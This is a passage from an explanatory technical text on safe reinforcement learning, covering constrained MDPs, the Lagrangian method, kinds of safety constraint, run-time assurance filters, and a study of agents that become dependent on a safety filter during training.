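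The designer didn't need to know each route's reward or how dangerous it is to set the limit. With the better brakes, which cut the fast route's crash rate to 0.1%, the same limit would let the robot take the fast route every time. A penalty of 2,500, chosen to be on the safe side, would have kept it on the slow route for no benefit. Ray and colleagues think constraints suit safety because a system usually reaches a point where it is safe enough, and making it safer is of no practical use.

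However, a budget also permits crashes, and in this example more crashes come with more reward, so the optimal policy uses the whole budget. A designer who sets the budget at 0.005 should expect an average of one crash every 200 runs, rather than treat that rate as a worst case.

The optimal policy also has to choose at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, explains that an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is not random, but a CMDP may not. A reward function on the same states and actions therefore cannot always replace the constraint. This counts against a strong reading of the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that maximising a single reward can express any goal.

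If a robot has an accident after choosing the dangerous route at random, its operator may have trouble defending the decision. The blog post names autonomous driving as an application where this matters. But ruling out random policies can greatly reduce the achievable reward, and even checking whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on all large problems.

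### The Lagrangian method

Most algorithms for CMDPs still use a penalty, but they adjust it during training. OpenAI's blog post describes the idea with its self-driving car: choose an acceptable collision rate, then raise the fine until the car meets it. The usual way to do this is the *Lagrangian method*. It combines the return and the constraint in one expression:

L = E[total reward] − λ × (E[total cost] − d)

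The number λ, called the *multiplier*, is the current penalty per unit of cost and is never negative. The algorithm changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower it. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and a larger λ lowers L. If the policy is under budget, the bracket is negative and a smaller λ lowers L. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, and average the total cost.
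2. Change the multiplier: new λ = old λ + α × (average cost − d), or zero if that is negative. The step size α sets how fast λ moves.
3. Change the policy to increase its return, counting r − λc as the reward at each step.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with λ = 0, a budget of 0.005 and a step size of 6,000. With no penalty the agent always takes the fast route, so its average cost is 0.01. The first update is

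λ = 0 + 6,000 × (0.01 − 0.005) = 30

With the multiplier at 30, the agent still takes the fast route, so the multiplier rises by another 30 at each update. After seven updates it reaches 210, and the agent switches to the slow route. The average cost is now zero, so the next update gives 210 + 6,000 × (0 − 0.005) = 180. The agent goes back to the fast route, the multiplier returns to 210, and the cycle repeats.

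Averaged over many updates, the crash rate is the 0.5% the designer asked for. But each individual policy either always takes the fast route, which exceeds the budget, or always takes the slow route, which earns less reward than the budget allows, so a researcher who stops training gets one or the other. Stopping at the correct multiplier, 200, wouldn't help. The two routes are tied at that value, so a fixed penalty of 200 doesn't favor the mixture that meets the budget over any other choice. Achiam warns more generally that policies during training may violate the constraint, and that only the policy at convergence is sure to satisfy it.

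The oscillation arises partly because the agent in the example switches completely after every update, whereas real algorithms change the policy a little at a time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates a problem with two actions and finds that the policy settles on the right mixture if the multiplier changes quickly and the policy slowly. If the speeds are reversed, the policy keeps swinging between extremes. According to the post, nearly all papers on learning in CMDPs that used two speeds had them reversed.

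Another remedy is to damp the multiplier. In the basic method, the multiplier only accumulates past violations, so it reacts late and then overshoots. Achiam adds a term proportional to the current violation so that it reacts sooner. Ramirez and colleagues used the same technique to solve their example, which no fixed penalty could do.

The step size must also be chosen, but a poor choice does less harm than a poor penalty because it affects how well the algorithm solves the problem without changing the problem itself. In the classification task where all 20 penalties missed the target, 15 of 20 step sizes met it. A multiplier that never stops growing often means that the constraint is impossible to satisfy.

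Rare failures are harder to handle because the algorithm estimates the average cost from a batch of episodes. If the fast route has a crash rate of 1%, a batch of 100 runs on it has a 37% chance of containing no crash, and the multiplier then falls even though the agent is over budget. If failures happen once in a million runs, almost every batch will contain none, leaving the algorithm nothing to learn from. The method therefore works best when violations are fairly common, as in many simulated tasks, but on an aircraft they must be rare.

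### Three meanings of "safe"

A limit on expected cost is one way to state a safety constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven common ones in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Tomilin and colleagues call the limit on expected cost the most widely adopted approach in research on safe reinforcement learning. It is popular partly because a cost has the same mathematical form as a reward, so algorithms built for rewards can handle both. But an average over episodes doesn't show how high the cost was in any one of them.

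The two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart, and each time step on which they are closer has a cost of 1. One policy keeps its distance in 99 flights out of 100 but spends 50 steps too close in the other. A second policy comes too close for one step in half of its flights. Both have an expected cost of 0.5 per flight, but the first breaks the constraint in 1% of flights and the second in 50%.

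A second kind of constraint, a *chance constraint*, limits the probability of any violation during an episode:

P(at least one violation) ≤ δ

With δ at 1%, the first of these policies is acceptable and the second is not. The two kinds of constraint are related, because an episode with any violation contains at least one:

P(at least one violation) ≤ E[number of violations]

Keeping the expected number below 0.01 therefore guarantees a violation probability of at most 1%. But the first policy would exceed that budget fifty times over, even though it meets the 1% limit. Wachi and colleagues explain that researchers often accept this excess caution because chance constraints are hard to handle directly. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers humanoid and aerial robots, notes that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply a chance constraint but the two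 are not equivalent.

The guarantee also fails if the algorithm discounts costs, as many do. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 500 steps into an episode counts as less than a hundredth of a crash at the start.

The strictest kind of constraint allows no violation in any episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares this with a limit on average damage in a small example. At each step, the agent can go left, which gives one point of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If expected damage may be at most 5, an agent that keeps no count of past damage does best by going left with probability 5/6 at every step. It gets 5 points on average, but does at least 10 units of damage in about 16% of episodes. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy is to go left exactly five times and then right, which also gets 5 points but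 keeps every episode within the limit.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, build this idea into a definition, the *safety-critical Markov decision process*. The designer specifies a set F of failure states, such as all positions in which the two aircraft are less than 30 metres apart. The problem is then:

maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

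subject to P(the state never enters F) = 1

Here γ is the discount factor, and "never" covers all future time. Every action the policy might take must therefore lead only to states from which some control can still avoid F forever. These states form the *safe set*. Avoiding F for one more step is not enough, because a wingman just outside the limit may already be closing too fast to avoid crossing it.

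For the delivery robot, only the slow route passes the test. The fast route would fail even if it earned a million points and crashed once in a billion runs. Oh and colleagues point out that a CMDP can permit rare catastrophic failures because it only limits an average. They treat their own problem as the limiting case of a CMDP with a budget of zero, and use that case to prove a result about training with a safety filter.

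No real machine has a failure probability of exactly zero, so the definition depends on what the model leaves out. If a model allows wind gusts of any strength, however unlikely, some gust will be strong enough to push the aircraft together, and no policy satisfies the constraint. Engineers therefore often assume a limit on gusts and other disturbances and require that no failure occur within it. Aviation's one-in-a-billion standard similarly combines a limit on probability with a strict requirement. An agent that meets a CMDP budget of 25 violations per episode is safe only in a much weaker sense.

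### Whether constraints only move the problem

Ray and colleagues themselves discuss a more basic objection to constraints. Many AI safety researchers worry about *alignment*, the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends. Critics say that constraints just move this problem from the reward function to the cost function. A reward function that looks correct may reward the wrong thing, but someone has to write the cost function too, and it can be wrong in the same ways.

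Ray and colleagues argue that constraints are compatible with other work on alignment. Some researchers learn rewards from human judgements instead of writing them by hand, and the same techniques could learn a cost function. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it should not do would make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever product is being assembled, whereas a reward for assembling one product is little help in learning to assemble another.

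This second part of the reply is plausible, but Ray and colleagues offer it as a conjecture and report no experiment testing it. The rule may also transfer less well than it seems. A cost function learned in a factory, where people stand upright and wear bright vests, might fail to detect a child on the floor of a house.

Knox and colleagues say their checks apply to cost functions as well. One check is to look for missing outcomes, because an outcome the function doesn't measure has no effect on its value. If the delivery robot's cost counts collisions with vehicles but not with cyclists, a budget of zero will not protect a cyclist. Another is to look for rules that prescribe behaviour in place of the result the designer wants. One published reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The same rule written as a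 constraint could be worse, because no amount of reward could justify breaking it.

The critics are right that a constraint can't correct a wrong idea of what counts as harm, but it does avoid a second way that a penalty can fail. A designer may list every kind of crash correctly and still set the penalty at 150 when the threshold is 200. With a constraint, the designer has to choose an acceptable number of crashes. Engineers, regulators and the public can argue about that number, whereas few people could say whether the penalty for a crash should be 150 points or 250.

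A stated limit also makes it harder to relax a requirement unnoticed. Ramirez and colleagues observe that reducing a penalty weakens the requirement but can look like routine tuning, whereas changing a budget from 0.005 to 0.01 openly doubles the number of crashes allowed. They still consider penalties suitable for preferences without a clear threshold, such as saving fuel. They also warn that a model may satisfy a constraint in training and break it after deployment, although the same can happen with requirements enforced by penalties.

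Achiam, a co-author of the 2019 paper, later argued for constraints by comparing them to ordinary engineering practice. Nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers list hazards, judge the likelihood and severity of each, and set requirements to control the risk. A constraint is a natural way to pass such a requirement to a learning algorithm. He thinks it is a mistake to discard these methods just because specifying an AI system's behaviour is difficult. But he also says that even the best constrained algorithm would not make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice unless someone had first assembled correct medical data and a way to test the answers.

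## How does run-time assurance work, and what must an environment supply for it?

A safety filter can prevent a particular crash if it intervenes early enough, whereas a cost budget only limits how many crashes an agent may have on average. Much of the theory of run-time assurance is about working out when the filter must intervene.

As a simple example, consider a car d metres from a wall, heading straight for it at v metres per second. Ten times a second, the agent chooses an acceleration u between −5 and 5 m/s². The safety constraint is d ≥ 0, which means the car must not go through the wall.

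### Safe now, and safe from now on

The *constraint set* contains every state that satisfies the safety constraints at that moment. For the car, this means any state with d ≥ 0, at any speed. A car 3 metres from the wall at 20 m/s is in the constraint set, but it needs 40 metres to stop, so it will crash whatever the agent does.

Control theorists exclude such states using invariance. A set of states is *forward invariant* under a given controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. It is *control invariant* if some controller, within the limits of the engine and brakes, makes it forward invariant. The *safe set* is the largest control invariant set inside the constraint set. Hobbs and colleagues call this set the viability kernel and use "safe set" for any forward invariant subset of the constraint set.

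Full braking stops the car in v²/(2 × 5) metres, so for a car moving towards the wall the safe set is

d ≥ v²/10

Under full braking, the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. The margin between them stays constant, so a car that starts in this set remains in it. No larger set would work, because the car can't brake any harder.

Published definitions don't always capture this. Hamilton and colleagues, who added the angle limit to Pendulum, define the safe set as the states from which some action keeps the next state in the constraint set. The car 3 metres from the wall at 20 m/s passes that test because one step of full braking leaves it about a metre away, but it hits the wall during the following step. The definition should require the next state to be in the safe set, not just the constraint set. Their pendulum filter is stricter than the definition because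 it checks many steps ahead.

A filter can also fail by simulating the wrong controller. Many filters predict the system's behavior under the primary controller over the next few seconds and switch to the backup if the prediction contains a violation. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show with a three-state counterexample that this does not guarantee safety, because the backup may be unable to prevent the violation by the time it appears in the prediction.

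Suppose the car starts 45 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, the agent always accelerates, and the filter looks one second ahead. The filter intervenes after about 0.8 seconds, when the car is 27 metres from the wall, travelling at 24 m/s, and needs 58 metres to stop. A longer look-ahead would prevent this crash, but for any fixed look-ahead Miller and colleagues can construct a system that needs a longer one.

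### Two ways to recognise a safe state

A filter therefore has to test whether the state after the proposed action would still be in the safe set.

*Explicit* monitoring uses a description of the safe set that engineers have worked out beforehand, usually a function h that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. For the car, h = d − v²/10. The check takes almost no time, but finding h can be very difficult. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) explains Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a numerical method that can compute the largest possible safe set. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. On a grid with 100 points per variable, the car has 10,000 states to check. CartPole, with four variables, has 100 million, and Walker2D, with 17, has 10³⁴. Engineers can settle for a smaller set that is easier to find,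 but the filter will then reject some safe actions.

*Implicit* monitoring does without this description. The filter simulates the backup controller, starting from the state that the proposed action would lead to, and accepts the action if two conditions hold:

- the system stays in the constraint set throughout the simulation
- the simulation ends in a *backup set*, a set of states in which the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely

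For the car, the backup controller can be full braking and the backup set can be any standstill in front of the wall. A simulation of a few seconds that ends in the backup set guarantees safety for all time, because a stopped car can stay stopped. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest safe circling paths as its backup set. For a spacecraft, they suggest safe orbits. They classify Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, as implicit because it predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre.

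Implicit monitoring moves work from the design stage to run time. If the surroundings change, engineers only have to update the simulation, whereas an explicit filter may need a new safe set. However, prediction errors tend to grow with the length of the simulation.

### Two ways to intervene

When the proposed action fails the test, a *simplex* filter switches to the backup controller:

u_act = u_des, if the next state under u_des is in the safe set

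u_act = u_b, otherwise

Here u_des is the action the agent proposes, u_b is the backup controller's action, and u_act is the action that reaches the motors.

An *active set-invariance filter* makes the smallest safe change instead:

u_act = the u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to the system staying in the safe set

Suppose again that the car starts 45 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and the agent always asks for full acceleration. The distances and speeds develop as follows:

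| | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45 | 20 | 40 |
| After step 1, accelerating at 5 m/s² | 42.975 | 20.5 | 42.025 |
| Step 2 if the car accelerated again | 40.9 | 21 | 44.1 |
| Step 2 with the simplex filter, braking at 5 m/s² | 40.95 | 20 | 40 |
| Step 2 with the minimal filter, braking at 2.67 m/s² | 40.94 | 20.23 | 40.94 |

Both filters allow the first step, because the car could still stop afterwards with almost a metre to spare, but they reject the second. The simplex filter then brakes as hard as possible, while the minimal filter brakes just hard enough to leave the car exactly the distance it needs to stop.

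The minimal filter has used up the whole margin, so it must brake at the full 5 m/s² from the next step until the car stops. The simplex filter keeps its margin of 0.95 metres, but that isn't enough for another step of acceleration until the car has slowed to 4.5 m/s. The minimal filter therefore makes the smallest change only for the current step. Wabersich and colleagues explain that an ideal filter would minimise the total change over all future time, but it would need to know in advance every action the agent was going to propose.

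A simplex filter sometimes switches rapidly back and forth between the agent and the backup controller, which Hobbs and colleagues warn can wear out motors and make for an unpleasant ride. Some designs therefore keep the backup in control until the system meets a separate release condition. A minimal filter intervenes more gradually but requires more mathematics and usually more computing.

The mathematics centres on how fast the margin h changes. An active set-invariance filter normally requires

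dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as the system nears the edge of the safe set, and can't shrink at all on the edge. If a suitable α exists, so that some available control always meets the condition, h is a *control barrier function*. For many machines the condition is linear in the control. The search for the closest safe action is then a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

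For the car, dh/dt = −v(1 + u/5). With α(h) = kh, where k is a positive number, the condition becomes

u ≤ 5 × (kh/v − 1)

With k = 10, the filter allows full acceleration at the start. At the second step, where h = 0.95 and v = 20.5, it requires u ≤ −2.68, almost the same as the exact answer of −2.67. With k = 1, it would brake at 3.75 m/s² at the start, when the car is 45 metres away. The designer can therefore choose k to make the filter intervene early and gently or late and abruptly.

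The most obvious choice of h, the distance d, doesn't work because its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain u. Acceleration changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards. Even a simple constraint may therefore need analysis before a filter can enforce it.

The two ways of monitoring and two ways of intervening combine into four kinds of filter. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) builds one of each for a spacecraft with speed limits. Hobbs and colleagues ran all four on a problem like the car's and found that the monitoring method made little difference. The two simplex filters behaved almost identically, as did the two minimal filters, which were slightly more cautious because of the α term. Only the explicit minimal filter works without a backup controller, and they still recommend one in case the search finds no solution.

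### What a gym has to expose

A gym that supports run-time assurance has to provide more than the five values that `step` returns. The filter needs:

- the safety constraints, as functions it can evaluate for states the system has not reached yet
- the current state, and a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, or else data from which to learn such a model
- a backup controller and a set of states in which that controller is known to keep the system safe
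- starting states inside the safe set, because no filter can rescue a car that starts 3 metres from the wall at 20 m/s

Researchers who train or evaluate an agent with the filter need two more things from each step:

- the action that the simulator actually carried out
- a flag that shows whether the filter intervened

If the gym reports only the agent's proposed action, a learning algorithm may credit acceleration with the results of the filter's braking. Without a flag that records when the filter intervenes, researchers can't tell an agent that drives well from one that the filter constantly corrects.

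### CartPole meets the requirements

CartPole can satisfy the whole list with modest effort. Its two failure conditions already work as constraint functions: 12 − |pole angle in degrees| ≥ 0 and 2.4 − |cart position| ≥ 0. The observation contains all four state variables, and a filter can use a copy of the equations of motion, which take only a few lines of code. Episodes start with the cart near the middle of the track and the pole almost upright. A wrapper can record the executed action and the interventions in `info`.

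A backup controller that pushes the cart in proportion to its position, its speed, and the pole's angle and angular velocity can keep the pole up from nearby states. But the standard task only allows a full push to the left or right, so a minimal filter can either accept the agent's push or reverse it.

The two constraints also interact. If the pole leans right, the cart has to move right to catch it, but there may be no room near the right end of the track. A state can therefore be far from the angle limit and still be outside the safe set. Engineers can't assume that a state is safe just because it is in the safe set for each constraint separately.

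### An Atari game mostly does not

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) added a safety filter to Atari agents and had to supply most of what the filter needed themselves. Apart from the screen, the Atari software reads only the score and the number of lives from the running game, so they wrote 43 safety properties by hand for 30 games. They call their choice of properties "highly subjective". In Assault, for example, the player loses a life if the gun overheats, so one property forbids overheating.

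They tested agents from five leading algorithms. All five violated 24 of the properties, including the one about the gun, even though an agent can always keep it from overheating by not firing. Only four properties held for every agent.

The team used the emulator, the program that imitates the old console, as its model and ran possible futures from the current state before choosing an action. The filter rejects any action that could lead to a violation within a set number of steps, then chooses the remaining action that the agent rates highest. Looking three steps ahead was enough to fix all the violations that the team considered simple.

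This filter has no backup set, so it guarantees safety only for the steps it looks ahead. In Bowling, the player throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses every pin. Looking that far ahead isn't feasible, because 18 joystick actions allow 5,832 action sequences over three steps and more than three trillion over ten. Holding fire would be a good backup controller for the gun in Assault, but most games have no simple policy that keeps the player alive.

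Sticky actions cause a further problem because the game would sometimes repeat the previous action instead of executing the safety filter's. The filter would have to find an action that is safe in either case.

Later work replaced some of the missing parts with learned ones. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) trains a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how the game will continue, along with a cost predictor and a backup policy that tries to keep costs low. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses networks that estimate the danger beyond the simulated steps, so the filter can account for later risks without simulating every step. These substitutes are useful, but the cost predictor needs examples of costs, so someone still has to decide what counts as a violation in each game.

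### Where the guarantee breaks down

The car's guarantee assumed brakes that deliver 5 m/s². If the road is wet and they deliver only 4 m/s², the filter still allows the first step of acceleration. After the minimal filter's first intervention, the car is 40.94 metres from the wall at 20.23 m/s and needs 51 metres to stop. It hits the wall at about 9 m/s, even under full braking.

Engineers can allow for a wet road by assuming a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² in the design, which changes the safe set to d ≥ v²/8. A car 45 metres away at 20 m/s is then outside the set, because it would need 50 metres to stop. On a dry road, the filter would brake unnecessarily.

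Disturbances such as wind require a similar allowance. If a tailwind can push the car towards the wall at up to 0.5 m/s², only 4.5 m/s² of braking is guaranteed. The car at 45 metres is still safe, since it needs 44.4 metres to stop, but the filter now rejects even the first step of acceleration. An explicit filter has to meet the barrier condition for every disturbance within the assumed limits. Hobbs and colleagues show that when these limits form a box or another shape with flat sides, checking the corners is sufficient. An implicit filter has to predict the range of paths that could result under the backup controller, and all of them have to stay safe.

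A faulty sensor can make the filter dangerous. If an F-16's navigation system reported the wrong attitude, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore added separate checks on the sensors and hardware, and Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed.

Computing time is another limit. To check one torque, Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum filter simulates up to 100 steps, so a 200-step episode can require 20,000 extra simulation steps. *Predictive safety filters* plan a sequence of future controls at every step. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes a lot of computing and that the amount is hard to predict, a serious problem for a controller that must respond within a fixed time. Aircraft computers may also be old or have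 little processing power, so designers sometimes prefer a simple rule such as "climb" to an optimal manoeuvre.

Each of these problems is a reason to make a filter more cautious, but a filter can also be too cautious. Auto GCAS's developers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

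A filter can also be too cautious because its backup controller is limited. If the backup can only brake, the filter will stop the car for an obstacle that the agent could easily have steered around. Miller and colleagues give an example in which such a filter never lets the primary controller act, even though the primary controller would be safe to use all the time.

They used reinforcement learning to train a policy that decides when to switch, with a reward for using the primary controller and a large penalty for violations. In simulated driving and flying tasks, the policy often increased the use of the primary controller by more than 50% and had no violations, while two look-ahead filters had some. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the trained policy because, in all but the simplest task, the other filters looked ahead for violations instead of for states from which the backup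 could no longer recover, the flaw that Miller and colleagues had identified. Their proof of safety applies only to an optimal switching policy, which training doesn't guarantee.

### Learning the filter when nobody has a model

According to Wabersich and colleagues, deriving and checking an accurate model is among the most time-consuming parts of designing a safety-critical controller. It may be impractical for a robot walking on rough ground. Several papers from 2026 therefore describe methods that learn part or all of the filter from data.

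Yin and colleagues keep the structure of a predictive safety filter but learn the numbers that would normally come from the model. They train the filter with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for safety and for leaving the proposed action unchanged. They also add a bonus for each step survived and a penalty for ending an episode early, which closes the loophole seen in the constrained pendulum. In simulations, the learned filter was safer, intervened less and needed less computation than both a model-based filter and an ordinary neural network.

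Because the learned filter is still a quadratic program, Yin and colleagues can also test mathematically whether it keeps the system safe when it starts from any state in a given set. The test covers only systems with linear dynamics and uses the matrices that describe those dynamics, so the proof requires a model even though the filter can run without one. The proof also assumes that the filter solves the program exactly at every step, but the fast version stops after a small, fixed number of iterations.

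*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) learns the dynamics but starts with a backup controller and a set of states in which that controller is safe. The learned model is a Gaussian process, which gives a margin of error with each prediction. The filter simulates one step of the agent's action followed by the backup controller, and accepts the action only if the predicted states, including their full margin of error, stay within the constraints and end inside the backup controller's safe set.

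On a CartPole task, the agent got the maximum return with no violations by the end of training, although it violated constraints early on, before the model's error estimates were reliable. In a version that rewarded the cart for moving at a target speed, the filtered agent averaged 31 points, while an agent trained with the Lagrangian method averaged 171 but was safe in only 81% of episodes.

The method did much worse on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The filter intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot stayed safe throughout and collected 1,000 points for staying upright, but only because the backup controller held it up. A safety score alone would have made this look like a success. Goodall attributes the result to the backup controller and the small set of states in which it was known to be safe. That controller came from a linear approximation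 of the simulator's dynamics, so on Hopper the method still relied on a model.

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, ask for less. Their method needs only a definition of failure and some initial data. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a group of neural networks to predict the next state. Where the networks disagree, the prediction is unreliable.
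2. Train a filter inside this learned model to avoid both failures and unreliable predictions.
3. Train the agent with the filter active, and add the new data to the model.

With more data, the model becomes reliable over a larger region, and the filter becomes less restrictive. In a CartPole task where the cart had to travel to a goal near its limits, the method had at most one failure in each training run. On that task and on Walker2D, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the alternatives, including the Lagrangian method. Its returns matched or exceeded those of the other safe methods, but a similar algorithm with no safety mechanism had higher returns.

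These are strong results for a filter that starts without a model or a backup controller. They don't guarantee safety, because the filter relies on a learned model that can be wrong even where the networks agree. The method also needs initial data, and the comparison doesn't count failures that occur while collecting it. Eisele and colleagues add that the method had trouble expanding the reliable region on Walker2D, which has many more variables than CartPole, and that it retrains both the filter and the agent from scratch in every round.

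Robots that rely on cameras need a further step, because a constraint such as "don't hit the table" isn't a simple function of pixels. *Latent safety filters* first compress the images into a shorter list of numbers, then learn both the dynamics and the safe set in terms of those numbers. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies this method to a walking humanoid, using both camera images and measurements from the robot's body.

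If the learned dynamics are wrong, the learned safe set will probably be wrong too. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses this by comparing the model's recent predictions with what happened. The filter uses the errors to estimate a range of possible states and checks safety against the worst one, so it is more conservative when the model has been predicting badly.

This doesn't help if the compression has discarded something important. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a filter can distinguish only what the compressed representation keeps. If wet and dry floors are represented by the same numbers, the filter has to treat them alike, so it will either stop a robot from walking quickly on a dry floor or let it walk quickly on a wet one.

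## What do agents learn when run-time assurance corrects them during training?

An agent that trains with a working safety filter never crashes, and it learns partly from the results of actions the filter substituted for its own. Its policy may therefore perform safely and well only while the filter is active, a condition called *dependence on run-time assurance*.

Much of the evidence comes from the 2022 ablation study by Hamilton and colleagues. In an ablation study, researchers remove or change one component at a time to find out what each contributes.

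### How the ablation study worked

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents on three tasks: the constrained pendulum, and spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions.

In the docking tasks, a 12-kilogram spacecraft starts at rest, 100 to 150 metres from a second one. It has to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s, and arriving any faster counts as a crash. The safety constraint is a speed limit that falls with the distance d:

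speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205 d

At 100 metres, the speed limit is about 0.4 m/s. Exceeding it doesn't end the episode, so an agent can speed for most of the way and still dock if it slows down in time. The agent earns 1 point for docking and 0.0125 points for each metre it gets closer. It loses 1 point if it crashes, drifts more than 200 metres away, or uses too much time or thrust.

The team trained agents with two algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO is *on-policy*, meaning it learns only from actions its current policy has just taken. SAC is *off-policy*, so it can also learn from stored experience, including actions chosen by another controller. For docking, the team tried filters with all four combinations of monitoring (explicit or implicit) and intervention (simplex or minimal). For the pendulum, it used only an implicit simplex filter.

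Reinforcement learning results depend heavily on chance, so Hamilton and colleagues trained every combination ten times with different random seeds. They then tested each trained agent over 100 episodes, both with the filter on and with it off.

### What the algorithm records when the filter intervenes

After every step, the algorithm stores the observation, the action, the reward and some information about what came next. If a filter has replaced the action, researchers have to decide which action to store and whether to change the reward. The study compared five configurations:

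| Configuration | Filter during training | Action recorded | Change to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Proposed | None |
| Punished baseline | No | Proposed | Penalty for violating a constraint |
| Filter | Yes | Proposed | None |
| Filter with punishment | Yes | Proposed | Penalty when the filter intervenes |
| Corrected action | Yes | Executed | None |

Suppose the car is heading for the wall and the agent proposes to accelerate, but a simplex filter brakes instead. In the "filter" configuration, the algorithm records accelerating as the action and slowing down as the result. With punishment, it records the same action and result with a lower reward. With the corrected action, it accurately records that the car braked, but the record doesn't show that the agent's own proposal was dangerous.

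Hamilton and colleagues also describe a sixth configuration, which they left for later work. It would store an estimate of the rejected action's outcome, so the agent could learn about dangerous actions without taking them.

### Success with the filter on and off

The clearest case of dependence was 2D docking with PPO and an implicit simplex filter. Agents trained with the filter docked in 92% of episodes with it on, but in only 34% with it off. When agents were also punished for interventions during training, success fell from 73% with the filter to 46% without it. In 3D docking with the same punishment, success didn't fall (89% with the filter and 92% without).

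These are the docking success rates for PPO, with the filter on and then off. The corrected-action agents are missing because they almost never docked.

| Task and filter | Baseline | Punished baseline | Filter | Filter with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | 60% / 47% | 67% / 68% | 85% / 83% | 88% / 89% |
| 2D, explicit minimal | 61% / 37% | 68% / 69% | 96% / 23% | 93% / 80% |
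| 2D, implicit simplex | 73% / 27% | 91% / 93% | 92% / 34% | 73% / 46% |
| 2D, implicit minimal | 49% / 20% | 78% / 76% | 96% / 19% | 95% / 77% |
| 3D, explicit simplex | 28% / 23% | 90% / 89% | 60% / 55% | 94% / 93% |
| 3D, explicit minimal | 44% / 28% | 88% / 89% | 68% / 54% | 89% / 89% |
| 3D, implicit simplex | 35% / 27% | 81% / 79% | 50% / 44% | 89% / 92% |
| 3D, implicit minimal | 3% / 26% | 3% / 80% | 3% / 0% | 3% / 0% |

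The largest falls came from agents trained in 2D with a minimal filter and no punishment. Their episode lengths suggest that they had learned to keep pushing forward and rely on the filter to limit their speed. A spacecraft that always travels at the speed limit takes about 310 seconds to reach the docking region from 125 metres away. With the filter on, these agents took about 330 one-second steps, and the filter intervened on about 290 of them. With the filter off, their episodes lasted about 130 steps. They exceeded the speed limit on nearly all of those steps, and four out of five episodes ended without docking.

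Agents can depend on the filter to stay safe even when their success rate barely changes without it. Agents trained in 2D with an explicit simplex filter and no punishment docked about equally often with the filter on or off, but with it off they broke the speed limit on 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode. With their filter off, agents trained in 2D with a minimal filter and punishment kept most of their success rate but broke the limit on about 150 steps per episode.

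A fall in success when the filter is turned off also doesn't prove that training with the filter caused the weakness. Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can form only in agents trained with run-time assurance. But their baseline agents, trained without a filter, docked in 73% of 2D episodes with the implicit simplex filter on and 27% with it off. Agents trained with that filter docked in 92% and 34%, so they had mainly become better at using it. Without the filter, both groups did about equally poorly, probably because nothing in their reward discouraged speeding.

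Chance accounts for some of the differences in the table. The punished baseline agents trained without any filter, so their four 2D groups should have had the same training. Without a filter, they docked in 68%, 69%, 93% and 76% of episodes. A gap of 20 points between two groups may therefore be due to chance. The fall from 92% to 34% is more reliable because it compares the same ten agents under two conditions. Even within a group, some agents became dependent on the filter and others didn't, which is why Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent.

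In the last row of the table, the filter seems to be at fault. It intervened at every step. The punished baseline agents docked in 80% of episodes without the filter but only 3% with it.

### Why punishment worked in some cases

Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size for future work, but their returns provide some evidence about it. The docking tasks have two safety penalties, 0.001 points for each step on which the filter intervenes and at least 0.1 points for each step over the speed limit. Test returns include both penalties, even for agents that trained without them.

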